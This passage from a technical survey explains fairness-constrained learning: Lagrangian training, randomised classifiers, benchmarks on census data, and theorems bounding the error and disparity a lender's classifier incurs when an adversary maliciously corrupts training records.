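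They proved that this is enough for a randomised classifier that nearly satisfies the true constraints on average. The accuracy guarantee is weaker because, as Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, it applies to the surrogate Lagrangian rather than the original problem. If the surrogate is so loose that no accurate model satisfies it, the guarantee is of little use.

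The randomised classifier initially contains one model for every round of training, which is impractical when it means storing thousands of neural networks. Cotter and colleagues proved that m + 1 models are enough for m constraints, with no loss in accuracy or fairness. This follows from a familiar property of linear programs. The learner chooses weights for the trained models that minimise the average loss, subject to the m constraints and the requirement that the weights add up to 1, and some optimal solution has at most m + 1 weights above zero. The loan table had four constraints, so five rules would always have been enough, and the solution used two. Fairlearn's linear program relies on the same property.

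The theorem for the original Lagrangian assumes that the learner nearly minimises its objective in every round, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee. However, the approach is flexible, and *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) applies it to any goal that can be written in terms of positive and negative decision rates, such as a minimum recall or a limit on how many decisions change when a company retrains its model.

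### The duality gap with non-convex losses

On the loan table with a 10-point tolerance, the best single rule's error is 8.4 points higher than the best mixture's. This difference is the duality gap. Chamon and colleagues asked when this gap is small enough for a single model to suffice, even if the loss is not convex.

Let P* be the lowest population loss of any model that meets the constraints, and D̂ the value of the game on the training data. Their bound is

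|P* − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(s r + B)

It holds with high probability under these conditions:

- Each loss changes at most s times as fast as the model's output.
- Training averages lie within B of population averages for all models at once.
- For any weighted average of models in H, or limit of such averages, H contains a single model whose output differs from it by at most r on average.
- Some model satisfies every constraint with room to spare. This keeps Δ, the largest total of the multipliers at the optimum, finite.

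Non-convex losses require three further assumptions. The task must be classification, no single feature vector may have positive probability, and the set of weighted averages must be decomposable. A decomposable set that contains two functions also contains any function that equals one of them in some region and the other elsewhere.

These extra conditions let a single function imitate a mixture. If the mixture uses one classifier 42% of the time and another 58%, the learner could divide the feature space into tiny regions and apply the first classifier in 42% of each region and the second in the rest. Everyone would get a fixed decision, and the group rates would match those of the mixture. The loan table has too few distinct records for this, so its gap remains.

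Taken literally, the conditions conflict. If the set of weighted averages contains both "approve everyone" and "approve no one", decomposability adds every other yes-or-no rule. No network of a fixed size can come close to all of them, so r cannot be small. The proof may need a close match only near the solution, which is a much weaker condition. Even so, the theorem is more useful for explaining why flexible models tend to have small gaps than for giving a lender a number to rely on.

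Each round of the training algorithm trains the model on the current Lagrangian, measures each violation, and raises or lowers the multipliers in proportion. The main theorem guarantees a good estimate of P*, but not that the final model is accurate or fair. On the loan table, the final model could be the high-and-middle rule, which breaks the tolerance. To guarantee accuracy and fairness together, Chamon and colleagues have to draw a model at random from all the rounds, which again gives a randomised classifier.

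For constraints on decision rates, they use a sigmoid to train the model and true counts to update the multipliers, as Cotter and colleagues do, but with a simpler update. If no training example lies within a distance t of the decision boundary, the error from replacing the count with the sigmoid σ is at most 2(1 − σ(t)) times the sum of the multipliers. With a sigmoid of slope 8, t = 0.5 and multipliers that sum to 1, this is about 0.036.

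The fairness experiment used logistic regression on COMPAS. The constraint allowed the predicted reoffending rate in each racial group to exceed the overall rate by at most 1 percentage point. On test data, accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. The predicted rate for African-American defendants fell from 52.2% to 1.5 percentage points above the overall rate, slightly over the limit. The rate for white defendants rose from 24.1% to 39.8%.

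The published confusion matrices also show that the model moved closer to equalized odds, although the constraint did not require it. The gap between the two groups fell from about 29 percentage points to below 5 for true positive rates, and from about 19 to below 5 for false positive rates. But the false positive rate for white defendants nearly doubled, from about 15% to 28%. The model could use race as a feature, and being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending before the constraint was applied but lowered them afterwards.

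### Benchmarks and software for neural networks

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared several constrained training methods on American census data. The main task was to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The network had two small hidden layers and could not use race as a feature. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between the two protected groups, white and non-white people, because this is easier to differentiate than a difference in rates.

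They tested four algorithms:

- The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual multiplier terms.
- SSL-ALM is a smoothed version that also keeps the model close to a running average of its earlier weights.
- The switching subgradient method estimates the violation at each step. It reduces the loss if the violation is within a tolerance, and otherwise reduces the violation.
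- Stochastic Ghost solves a small quadratic problem at each step, with linear approximations of the constraints.

The baselines were stochastic gradient descent with and without a fairness penalty from the Fairret library. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data, with the paper's disparity measures converted to gaps between the two groups.

| Method | Error | Gap in positive predictions | Average of the gaps in true and false positive rates |
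|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.9% | 19.6 points | 31.0 points |
| Fairret penalty | 21.1% | 18.2 points | 28.2 points |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 17.2 points | 24.6 points |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 11.6 points | 22.8 points |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 16.6 points | 21.6 points |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 20.6 points | 33.6 points |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. Both still left large disparities. The differences in error were not much bigger than the variation between runs, which was about 2 points for several methods. Ordinary training reduced the loss fastest but violated the constraint.

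The switching method satisfied the constraint better than any other method, but its gaps in rates were slightly larger than with no constraint. Kliachkin and colleagues attribute this to settings that favoured the loss over the constraint, which contradicts their observation that the switching method reduced the loss less than the other methods did. The constraint itself is a more likely cause, because two groups can have equal average losses but very different rates of positive predictions.

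Another test used data from Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status. The constrained methods reduced the loss while respecting the limits. A penalty tuned in advance did about as well, although it eventually broke the limit for divorced people on test data. Its results depended heavily on the penalty's weight, whereas SSL-ALM was less sensitive to its settings. The benchmark's software can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups, but these experiments used only two or five.

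None of the algorithms has a convergence guarantee for this problem. The loss and the constraints are non-convex, they have kinks where the network's units switch on, and the learner can only estimate them from random batches. Each existing proof excludes at least one of these features. The proof for SSL-ALM, for example, covers only linear constraints.

There is no accepted standard method or software either. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) released *humancompatible.train*, a package for the widely used neural network library PyTorch, and compared it with three alternatives. Cooper concentrates on Lagrangian methods, GeoTorch handles only certain smooth geometric constraints, and CHOP is no longer actively maintained. A demonstration on the Virginia data constrained positive rates instead of losses, requiring each group's rate to be within 5 points of the overall rate. SSL-ALM and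 the switching method both kept the rates within bounds in one-minute runs, and SSL-ALM reduced the loss faster.

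## Limits on any learner when training data are maliciously corrupted

The guarantees for constrained learning assume that the training examples come from the population the lender will later face. If they do, the margins for sampling error shrink as the lender collects more loans. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that when an adversary can rewrite a small share of the records, for some hypothesis classes no learner can avoid extra error and extra disparity, however many records it has. The extra disparity grows as the smaller group shrinks.

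### The malicious noise model

Leslie Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985. The model produces a training set in four steps:

1. The lender draws n clean examples (X, A, Y) independently from the population.
2. Each example falls into the adversary's hands with probability α, whatever it contains and whatever happens to the others.
3. The adversary replaces those examples with anything it likes, including new features, groups and labels. It cannot touch the rest.
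4. The learner receives all n examples, with no sign of which ones the adversary controlled.

The corruption rate α must be below ½. With 10,000 loans and α = 1%, the adversary controls 100 records, give or take 10.

The adversary knows the population, the clean examples and the learner's algorithm, while the learner sees only the corrupted data. Konstantinov and Lampert give both unlimited computing power because they want to know what can be learned from the data, regardless of how long the computation takes. The adversary's only restriction is that the records it can corrupt are chosen at random.

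Few lenders face an adversary this well informed, but a learner that withstands one also withstands clerical errors, biased surveys and any other corruption of a random share α of the records, whatever the cause. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes malicious noise as among the most difficult kinds for a learner. In weaker models, the adversary can change only the labels or only the recorded group memberships.

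Without a fairness constraint, the damage is modest. Blanc (2026) recounts in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that when a fraction α of the data is corrupted, a learner that returns a deterministic classifier cannot guarantee an error below about α/(1 − α), and that ERM achieves this. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) expresses the same result as a limit on the corruption rate, which must be below e/(1 + e) to guarantee an error of e. Corrupting one per cent of the records therefore lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

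### The theorem for demographic parity

Let p₀ be the smaller group's share of the population, p₁ = 1 − p₀ the larger group's, and w = α/(1 − α). Konstantinov and Lampert proved that there is a finite hypothesis class H on which every learner has a bad case. In that case, with probability at least ½, the classifier ĥ that it returns satisfies both of these inequalities:

- R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≥ min(w, 2p₀p₁)
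- D(ĥ) − D(h*) ≥ min(w/(2p₀p₁), 1)

Here h* is another member of H, which the learner should have chosen. The table gives the disparity that the learner cannot avoid.

| Smaller group's share | Excess disparity, α = 1% | Excess disparity, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 10.5 points |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 29.2 points |
| 2% | 25.8 points | 100 points |

At α = 1%, the excess error is 1.0 percentage point in every row. The disparity depends on group size because the same number of bad records is a larger share of a smaller group. In 10,000 loans, 100 planted records hardly affect the overall error rate, but they are a large addition to a 2% group, which has only about 200 genuine members.

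The theorem fixes the class H first, then the learner, then the population and the adversary, so the last two can be tailored to the learner's weaknesses. Another learner might do well on that population but would do badly on some other one. The theorem covers only proper learners, which must return a member of H. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) avoid part of the damage by dropping that restriction in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*.

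### Two populations with identical training data

The proof uses a method that Kearns and Li developed for learning without fairness constraints. It sets up two populations with different best classifiers, and an adversary that makes their training data look the same.

Suppose there are four types of applicant, and a classifier's only input is the applicant's type. H contains two classifiers, h_S and h_T. Both approve type 1 and refuse type 2, but h_S approves type 3 and refuses type 4, while h_T does the reverse.

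The populations, S and T, also differ only in types 3 and 4, which each make up w/2 of all applicants. In S, type 3 consists of members of the smaller group who repay, and type 4 of members of the larger group who default. In T, the two are swapped. Half of the adversary's records are type 3 and half are type 4, each as it would appear in the other population. For α = 1% and a smaller group of 10%, the expected numbers in 10,000 training records are as follows.

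| Record | If the population is S | If the population is T |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, larger group, repaid | 8,860 genuine | 8,860 genuine |
| Type 2, smaller group, defaulted | 940 genuine | 940 genuine |
| Type 3, smaller group, repaid | 50 genuine | 50 planted |
| Type 3, larger group, defaulted | 50 planted | 50 genuine |
| Type 4, larger group, defaulted | 50 genuine | 50 planted |
| Type 4, smaller group, repaid | 50 planted | 50 genuine |

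Each rare type has share w/2, and a fraction 1 − α of the records stays genuine. Genuine records of each rare type therefore make up (1 − α) × w/2 = α/2 of the data, the same fraction as the adversary plants.

In population S, h_S makes no errors. It approves 5.1% of the smaller group and 99.4% of the larger, a disparity of 94.4 points. h_T misclassifies both rare types, for an error of 1.01%. It approves nobody in the smaller group and everybody in the larger, so its disparity is 100 points. Choosing h_T in S therefore adds 1.01 percentage points of error and 5.6 points of disparity, and choosing h_S in T adds the same amounts.

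The training data have the same distribution in S and T, so the learner returns h_T with the same probability in both. If that probability is at least ½, the learner fails in S at least half the time. Otherwise, it fails in T more than half the time.

More data cannot help the learner, because it would only give more precise estimates of the six proportions in the table, which are the same for S and T. Knowing α, both populations and the adversary's plan would not help either. This limit therefore differs from the sampling margins in Donini and colleagues' theorem, and from the disparity in *No-Free-Fairness*, which comes from having a finite sample of clean data.

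Even the better classifier in this example has a disparity of 94.4 points, so any lender with a reasonable tolerance would reject both. The example becomes more convincing at higher corruption rates or with smaller groups. When w reaches 2p₀p₁ (at α = 3.8% for a 2% group), the better classifier has no disparity, while the worse one still has a disparity of 100 points. Beyond that rate, the adversary leaves some of its records unchanged.

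### The theorem for equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the relevant size is not the group but its members who repay. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and repay, with r₀ the smaller. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that the excess error can be at least

min(w, 2r₀, 2(1 − r₀ − r₁))

and the excess disparity at least

min(w/(2r₀), 1, (1 − r₀ − r₁)/r₀)

under the same conditions as before. In the loan table, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.5, so a corruption rate of 1% gives an excess disparity of 5.1 points. If the smaller group is 2% of applicants and half of its members repay, r₀ is 0.01 and the excess is 50.5 points.

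The construction has five types. Types 1 and 2 now contain people who repay, type 1 from the larger group and type 2 from the smaller, and both classifiers approve them. Types 3 and 4 work as before. Type 5 contains the remaining defaulters, whom both classifiers refuse. In each population, one classifier now has no errors and no disparity. The other refuses some of the smaller group's members who would repay, about half of them when r₀ = 0.01.

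In this example, corruption also prevents a fairness constraint from distinguishing the two classifiers during training. With r₀ = 0.01 and α = 1%, 10,000 training records contain about 149 repaid loans in the smaller group, 50 of them planted. Both classifiers approve 99 of the 149 and all the repaid loans in the larger group, so both have a measured disparity of 33.6 points. A lender with a tolerance of 10 points would reject both, including the perfect one. Loosening the tolerance enough to admit the perfect classifier would also admit the other, which has a true disparity of 50.5 points.

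### Excess disparity at the best possible accuracy

A lender cannot always detect corruption from a classifier's error rate. Konstantinov and Lampert proved a separate theorem for demographic parity in which the learner returns a classifier with the lowest error in H, but with probability at least ½ its disparity is still too high, by the amount given in the table of excess disparities.

The proof reuses the four-type example, except that everyone of type 3 or 4 now repays. Each classifier approves one of these types and wrongly refuses the other. Since the two types are equally common, both classifiers have an error of w/2, or about 0.5% at α = 1%, in both populations. In S, h_S refuses members of the larger group and h_T refuses members of the smaller one, so h_T has the higher disparity. The adversary again plants records that match the other population.

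Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the unfairness, because no classifier in H is more accurate. Measuring disparity would reveal it, but many lenders don't record an applicant's group when they make decisions, often for privacy reasons. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that the bias could then go unnoticed for a long time, while the classifier carries biases in the training data into future decisions. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports a practical attack with a similar effect.

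Setting aside some of the training records for testing is also not enough. If the adversary has corrupted those too, h_S and h_T both have a measured error of 1% and, with a 10% group, a measured disparity of 94.6 points. The lender needs records it can trust, though not many in this example. A single genuine applicant of type 3 or 4 is enough to identify the real population, and about one clean record in 99 is of these types. A lender that knew the two candidate populations would therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one such applicant by checking 300 records. Real corruption is harder to resolve because the lender doesn't know what to look for, but Konstantinov and Lampert also recommend a small verified dataset, for training as well as testing.

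The corresponding theorem for equal opportunity is weaker. Its bound on the excess disparity is

min(w/(2r₀), 1) × (1 − r₀/r₁)

With the loan table's figures and α = 1%, this is 4.0 points instead of 5.1. The bound is zero when both groups have the same number of members who repay. Konstantinov and Lampert believe the extra factor comes from their method of proof and is not a real protection.

### How close a learner can come

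To show that the lower bounds are nearly achievable, Konstantinov and Lampert analysed two learners and proved that each matches the bounds up to a constant factor. In these results, unlike in the lower bounds, the learner is fixed first, and the guarantee then holds for any population, any adversary and any H with a finite VC dimension.

The weighted learner puts a fixed price λ on disparity and minimises R̂(h) + λD̂(h) on the corrupted data. With enough data, R + λD in the population exceeds its lowest possible value by at most

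3α + 2λΔ, where Δ = 2α/(p₀/3 + α)

When α is much smaller than p₀, Δ is about 6α/p₀. The guarantee and the lower bound are then both multiples of α for the error and of α/p₀ for the disparity.

The component-wise learner controls error and disparity separately:

1. Find the lowest error and the lowest disparity that any member of H has on the corrupted data.
2. Keep the classifiers whose error is within 3α of that minimum and whose disparity is within 2Δ of it, with some allowance for sampling.
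3. Return any classifier that remains. If none does, return any member of H.

Its guarantee assumes that a single classifier has both the lowest error and the lowest disparity in the population. Corruption can change that classifier's measured error and disparity by only a limited amount, so it nearly always remains after step 2. With enough data, any other classifier that remains exceeds its error by at most 6α and its disparity by at most 4Δ. The lender has to know α and p₀, which it could estimate by verifying a random sample of records.

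The assumption suits equal opportunity, which a perfect classifier always satisfies, better than demographic parity. For equal opportunity, p₀ becomes r₀ in both guarantees.

Both learners need a number of examples proportional to 1/α² before sampling error falls to the level of the corruption. If H is finite and contains a perfect classifier, a variant for equal opportunity needs a number proportional only to 1/α. This variant keeps the classifiers that make few errors and refuse few of the people in either group who repaid. Fewer examples suffice because a perfect classifier refuses none of these people, and a count close to zero varies less from sample to sample.

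The constant factor is large, however. For α = 1% and a 10% group, 4Δ is 185 points, which guarantees nothing because a disparity cannot exceed 100 points. The bound is below 100 points only if α is below p₀/21, or about 0.48% for this group. Even then, the upper bound is about 40 times the lower one.

Much of that gap comes from allowances for finite samples. With unlimited data, Blum and colleagues show that the adversary can move a group's measured approval rate by at most

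M = α/((1 − α)p₀ + α)

For α = 1%, M is 9.2 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the data and 33.6 points for one that makes up 2%. Unless the groups are nearly equal in size, the adversary changes the measured disparity most by planting all its records in the smaller group, so the measured disparity is also within that group's M of the true disparity.

This figure gives a better guarantee for constrained ERM. Suppose the lender wants a disparity of at most ε, and h* is the most accurate classifier that achieves it. On the corrupted data, h* has a disparity of at most ε + M, so the lender sets its tolerance to that value. The resulting classifier has a true disparity of at most ε + 2M. Its excess error is at most w, because the planted records can lower its measured error relative to that of h* by at most α, and the genuine records make up the other 1 − α of the data.

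For α = 1% and a 10% group, the lender's excess error is thus guaranteed to be at most 1.01 percentage points, which equals the lower bound. The disparity can exceed ε by up to 18.3 points, about three times the lower bound of 5.6. The widened tolerance resembles the one in Donini and colleagues' theorem, but M does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

### How far the worst case represents practice

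Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds concern a class they built for the proof, which contains two classifiers, neither of them constant. If H contains the rule that approves everyone, a learner can always return that rule and be perfectly fair under either measure, whatever the adversary does. Most common classes contain this rule, including linear rules with an intercept and decision trees. Konstantinov and Lampert acknowledge this, so they claim only that no learner can succeed on all finite classes, not that every class is vulnerable.

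How useful a constant rule is depends on the example. In the demographic parity example with a 10% group, approving everyone removes the disparity with an error of 10%. A lender with an ordinary tolerance for disparity would have to choose this rule even with clean data, so the adversary would achieve nothing. In the equal opportunity example, the lender would replace a perfect classifier with a rule that approves every defaulter. If half of all applicants default, its error would rise from 0 to 50%.

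Both examples also work only if the classifier is not given the applicant's group. In both S and T, applicants of types 3 and 4 repay if they belong to the smaller group and default if they belong to the larger one, and the planted records follow the same pattern. A classifier that approved these types only in the smaller group would make no mistakes in either population.

Letting a classifier use the group is not a general defence, though. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) proved an impossibility result for such classifiers against an adversary that can change only the group records but chooses which ones. The result covers any class of classifiers that can label three feature vectors, each combined with either of two groups, in all 64 possible ways. Decision trees and SVMs meet this condition, as does any class much more flexible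 than a few fixed rules.

Such a class can always be fair by approving all six combinations, but being both fair and accurate is harder. Suppose the lender requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher. For every corruption rate above zero, there are populations in which no learner can guarantee both a ratio above 50% and an excess error below one half. The result relies on populations in which the best fair classifier approves very few members of some group. If the lender knows that this classifier's approvals in each group make up at least a share m of all applicants, Celis and colleagues can guarantee an excess error of about 2α and a shortfall in the ratio of order α/m. This is the same dependence on group size as before, except that only the group's approved members count.

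The four-type example is also unrealistic because it repeats records. Types 3 and 4 each account for 1% of its training data, whereas real loan files with many features rarely contain the same record twice. Blanc calls an input that keeps recurring a heavy point. Without fairness constraints, a learner can halve the best deterministic error, to about ½ × α/(1 − α), if there are no heavy points and the learner is allowed to return a classifier outside H. Blanc's theorems do not cover demographic parity or equal opportunity, so they do not show whether the limit on disparity would fall too.

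Malicious noise may be too mild a model in some respects. Someone who falsifies loan records would probably choose which ones to change. In the nasty noise model, the adversary sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which records to corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds also hold in this model because its adversary is stronger, but Konstantinov and Lampert left open whether it could do more damage.

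*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of noise for learning without fairness constraints. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class to error e under malicious noise at rate α, whatever the population, then another efficient algorithm can learn it to an error of about e(1 − α) + α under nasty noise at the same rate. For e = α/(1 − α), this is 2α, so nasty noise, the stronger of the two, roughly doubles the error. The difference can be much larger when the learner only has to handle one known distribution of features. In that setting, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some classes can be learned efficiently with malicious noise but not with a hundredth as much nasty noise.

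With fairness constraints, the best evidence comes from Celis and colleagues, who extended their guarantee to nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which records to corrupt. If the best fair classifier approves a reasonable share of every group, m is roughly proportional to p₀, and their bound of order α/m matches the α/p₀ in Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bound. In that case, giving the adversary this choice makes the disparity worse by at most a constant factor.

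## How randomised classifiers change those limits

Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds apply to a learner that must return a single member of H. Randomising weakens these bounds, as their four-type example shows. In that example, the learner cannot tell from the training data whether the population is S or T, so it has to choose blindly between h_S and h_T. If it instead returns an even mixture, which makes a new random choice between the two classifiers for each applicant, its excess error and excess disparity are half those of the wrong classifier in either population. At α = 1% with a 10% group, the excess error falls from 1.0 percentage point to 0.5 and the excess disparity from 5.6 points to 2.8. Uneven weights would reduce both excesses in one population but increase them in the other.

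Without fairness constraints, Blanc's learner can halve the error even when some records keep recurring, as long as it may randomise. It mixes rules that each take a majority vote among up to seven members of H. For some classes, no mixture of single members achieves the same error.

Blum and colleagues instead use randomness to make a fair classifier look fair again when corruption has made it look unfair.

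### Overriding some decisions at random

Take a classifier h and two numbers p and q between 0 and 1. The classifier h with subscripts p and q works as follows:

- With probability 1 − p, it follows h.
- With probability p, it ignores h and approves the applicant with probability q.

The expanded class PQ(H) contains every classifier of this form with h in H. The lender may use a different h, p and q for each group. A learner that returns a member of PQ(H) is improper, since most members of PQ(H) are not in H.

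Blum and colleagues assume that H contains a classifier that satisfies the fairness measure exactly in the population, and h* is the most accurate such classifier. They require the learner's classifier to satisfy the measure exactly on the corrupted data and compare its error on clean data with that of h*.

Suppose h* approves 60% of each group, the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants and α = 1%. Of 10,000 training records, 990 are genuine records from the smaller group, and h* approves 594 of them. The adversary adds 100 records to this group, all of which h* refuses. The measured approval rate falls to 594/1,090, or 54.5%, so h* no longer satisfies demographic parity on the data. The lender can correct this with p = 0.121 and q = 1 in the smaller group. It then approves about 60 of the 496 records that h* refuses, and the measured rate returns to 654/1,090 = 60%.

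Among genuine applicants, the override changes 12.1% of the refusals in the smaller group, or 0.48% of all decisions, so the error can rise by at most 0.48 percentage points. But it also raises the smaller group's true approval rate to 64.8%, creating a real disparity of 4.8 percentage points where there was none.

In general, let F be the true approval rate of h* and F̃ its measured rate in one group. If corruption has lowered the measured rate, the lender sets q = 1 and p = (F − F̃)/(1 − F̃). If corruption has raised it, the lender sets q = 0 and p = (F̃ − F)/F̃. Both groups then have a measured rate of F. The override changes the decision for at most a fraction |F − F̃| of the group. This fraction is never more than M, the largest shift the adversary can cause. For α = 1%, the limits are as follows.

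| Group's share of applicants | Largest shift in its measured rate (M) | Largest share of all decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.2 points | 0.92% |
| 2% | 33.6 points | 0.67% |

The adversary can shift a small group's rate much further than a large group's, but correcting the shift affects few people. Blum and colleagues add the limits for the two groups and bound the total by 2α/(1 − α), but the adversary has to divide its records between the groups, so the total is at most α/(1 − α), or 1.01% here.

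The proof builds the corrected classifier from h* and F, which the learner doesn't know. With unlimited data, the learner can search PQ(H) for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted data among those that satisfy demographic parity exactly on that data. The planted records can add at most another α/(1 − α) to the chosen classifier's error, so the total excess error is at most about 2 percentage points. Even without a fairness constraint, no learner can avoid a loss of order α, so demographic parity increases the loss by at most a constant factor.

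### Equal opportunity and the square root of α

Equal opportunity is harder to repair. Suppose half of each group repays, H contains a perfect classifier, and again α = 1% and the smaller group's share is 10%. In 10,000 records, the smaller group has 495 genuine repaid loans and 495 defaults. The adversary adds 100 records with the features of this group's defaulters but labels them as repaid. The perfect classifier now approves 495 of the group's 595 loans labelled as repaid, so its measured true positive rate is 83.2% for this group and 100% for the larger group.

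The lender can equalise the rates by refusing 16.8% of the larger group's good applicants at random, which adds 7.6 percentage points of error. Or it can approve everyone in the smaller group who looks like a defaulter, which adds 5 points. Combinations of the two add between 5 and 7.6 points, so equalising the rates raises the lender's error by at least 5 points.

Under demographic parity, the same 100 records would cause a loss of only 0.4 points, because the lender could approve any 50 of the group's 595 refused records. Equal opportunity counts only records labelled as repaid, and the 100 planted ones look exactly like the 495 genuine defaults. To approve all the planted records, the lender has to approve all 595.

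They prove that the worst-case loss for equal opportunity is of order √α, and that no learner, proper or improper, can avoid it. The hard case is a group whose share of the population is √α. (In their main text, the best classifier for this case has a high but imperfect true positive rate, whereas in the proof it has a perfect one, as here.) If a group has share r, the lender can override every decision in it, which adds at most r to the loss. If the group is large, the adversary can shift its true positive rate only by an amount of order α/r, and correcting that shift adds a loss of at most the same order. The smaller of r and α/r is largest when r = √α.

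In this construction, accuracy falls by √α/2 for corruption rates α up to about 7%. If the smaller group makes up 1% of the population, corrupting one record in 10,000 can therefore lower accuracy by half a percentage point, which is 50 times the corruption rate.

### When a tiny group determines everyone's decisions

Equalized odds can reduce accuracy much more. Suppose the smaller group is about as rare as the corruption, with 100 genuine records among 10,000, and half of each group repays. The adversary copies each of the 100 records and reverses the label on the copy. Every classifier treats a record and its copy alike, so the measured true and false positive rates in this group are always equal. Equalized odds then requires the two rates to be equal in the larger group as well. A classifier that approves good and bad risks at the same rate is wrong half the time, because half the group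 repays. This holds even if the larger group's records, which are intact, would allow perfect predictions. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised classifier also gives identical records the same probability of approval.

The same attack works against predictive parity. In the smaller group, exactly half of the records in any approved set have a repaid label. The larger group must match that rate, so for every applicant the lender approves there who repays, it must also approve one who defaults. The lender's error in the larger group is again 50%. Predictive parity requires some approvals in each group, so the lender can't avoid the problem by refusing everyone in the smaller group.

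Calibration does not link the groups in this way. Blum and colleagues start from the true repayment probabilities, rounded to a finite set of scores, and recalibrate each group separately on the corrupted data. If 1,900 records share a score of 0.7 and the adversary adds 100 defaults with the same score, the repayment rate falls to 66.5%, and the lender changes the score to 0.665. A score never changes by more than the planted share of its records, so the average change over all applicants is of order α. The theorem assumes the lender may choose new score values after the corruption.

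The next table gives the extra error, in percentage points, that the lender incurs by enforcing exact fairness on the corrupted data, under an attack aimed at each measure. The figures are for the case where half of each group repays, a perfect classifier is available and α = 1%. For calibration, the figure is instead the average change in the score.

| Measure | Worst case over all group sizes | 10% group | 1% group |
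|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Order α | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Calibration, with new score values allowed | Order α | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Equal opportunity | Order √α | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Equalized odds | Constant | 8.3 | 49.5 |
| Predictive parity | Constant | 9.1 | 49.5 |

The constant losses occur only when a group is about as rare as the corruption. With a 10% group, the loss under equalized odds is less than twice the loss under equal opportunity, but with a 1% group it is about 100 times as large. A lender choosing between these two measures should therefore compare its smallest group's share of the data with a realistic corruption rate.

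Blum and colleagues also introduce parity calibration, which requires calibrated scores and the same distribution of scores in each group. After the copying attack, the only calibrated score for the smaller group is 50%, so everyone in the larger group must receive 50% too, and the loss is again constant. A group's calibrated scores average to its recorded repayment rate, so two groups with the same distribution of scores must have the same recorded rate. One planted record can break that equality and leave no scores that satisfy parity calibration. Blum and colleagues say the measure needs further study before anyone uses it in a sensitive setting.

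The analysis of minimax fairness, which limits the error in the worst-off group, is only informal. Whatever the learner does, the adversary can keep the error high in a group whose size is of order α, so the learner can't come close to the worst-group error achievable on clean data.

### Fair on which data?

Konstantinov and Lampert measure both error and disparity on clean data, whereas Blum and colleagues measure error on clean data but fairness on the corrupted data. This matters in the equal opportunity example with a 10% group. Of the 595 records that look like the smaller group's defaulters, 495 are genuine defaults, so ordinary ERM refuses them all and returns the perfect classifier. That classifier fully meets Konstantinov and Lampert's criteria but fails Blum and colleagues' definition, because its true positive rates on the corrupted data differ by 16.8 points. To meet that definition,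 the lender has to add 5 points of error to correct a disparity that is absent from the clean data.

The losses of order √α or larger therefore come from requiring exact fairness on corrupted data. Konstantinov and Lampert's bounds instead describe what a learner restricted to H cannot infer from the data.

Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds on the excess error never exceed α/(1 − α), and their component-wise learner, which is proper, keeps the excess error within 6α when its assumption holds and it has enough data. In their theorems, the excess disparity can stay large as α falls, but only if the smaller group shrinks too. Blum and colleagues, however, say that Konstantinov and Lampert showed that proper learners suffer an accuracy loss of Ω(1), meaning a loss that stays above some constant however small α is. The definitions also explain this discrepancy between the statement and the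 theorems.

The misunderstanding may come from their remark that the adversary can keep a learner "a constant away" from the optimum. That gap stays constant as the amount of data grows, but not as α falls.

Blum and colleagues' definition does imply a constant accuracy loss for proper learners. Suppose half of each group repays and H contains only a perfect classifier and the rule that approves everyone. A tiny amount of corruption can give the perfect classifier unequal approval rates on the data. A proper learner that must satisfy exact parity on that data then has to approve everyone, so its error rises from 0 to 50%. The expanded class loses only order α in accuracy, so it improves on proper learning under their definition.

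A proper learner can also avoid the loss by widening its tolerance, as constrained ERM did in the analysis of malicious noise. The table compares the two methods' guarantees for demographic parity with unlimited data, α = 1%, a 10% group and an exactly fair h*.

| Method | Excess error, at most | True disparity, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained ERM over H with tolerance M | 1.0 point | 18.3 points |
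| Exact measured parity over PQ(H) | 2.0 points | 9.2 points |

The second method halves the bound on disparity and doubles the bound on error. Both methods' bounds on disparity are of order α/p₀, the same order as Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bound. Blum and colleagues' guarantee of order α for accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a large disparity when a group is small. In the first example above, with a 2% group instead of a 10% one, the override would leave a real disparity of 13 points.

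Their definition suits a lender that has to demonstrate fairness on the records it holds. But applicants experience the disparity on clean data, so a lender that suspects its records are corrupted should not aim for exact parity on them.

### What the guarantees assume

Classifiers in the expanded class need each applicant's group at the time of the decision and make some decisions at random, as does Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure. Blum and colleagues do not address how many examples the learner needs or how long the search takes. They prove that PQ(H) contains a good classifier but give no efficient algorithm for finding it, and minimising the exact number of mistakes is already NP-hard for halfspaces. Their adversary is slightly weaker than Konstantinov and Lampert's because it sees only the records drawn so far, but they state that their upper bounds for demographic parity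 and equal opportunity hold against both.

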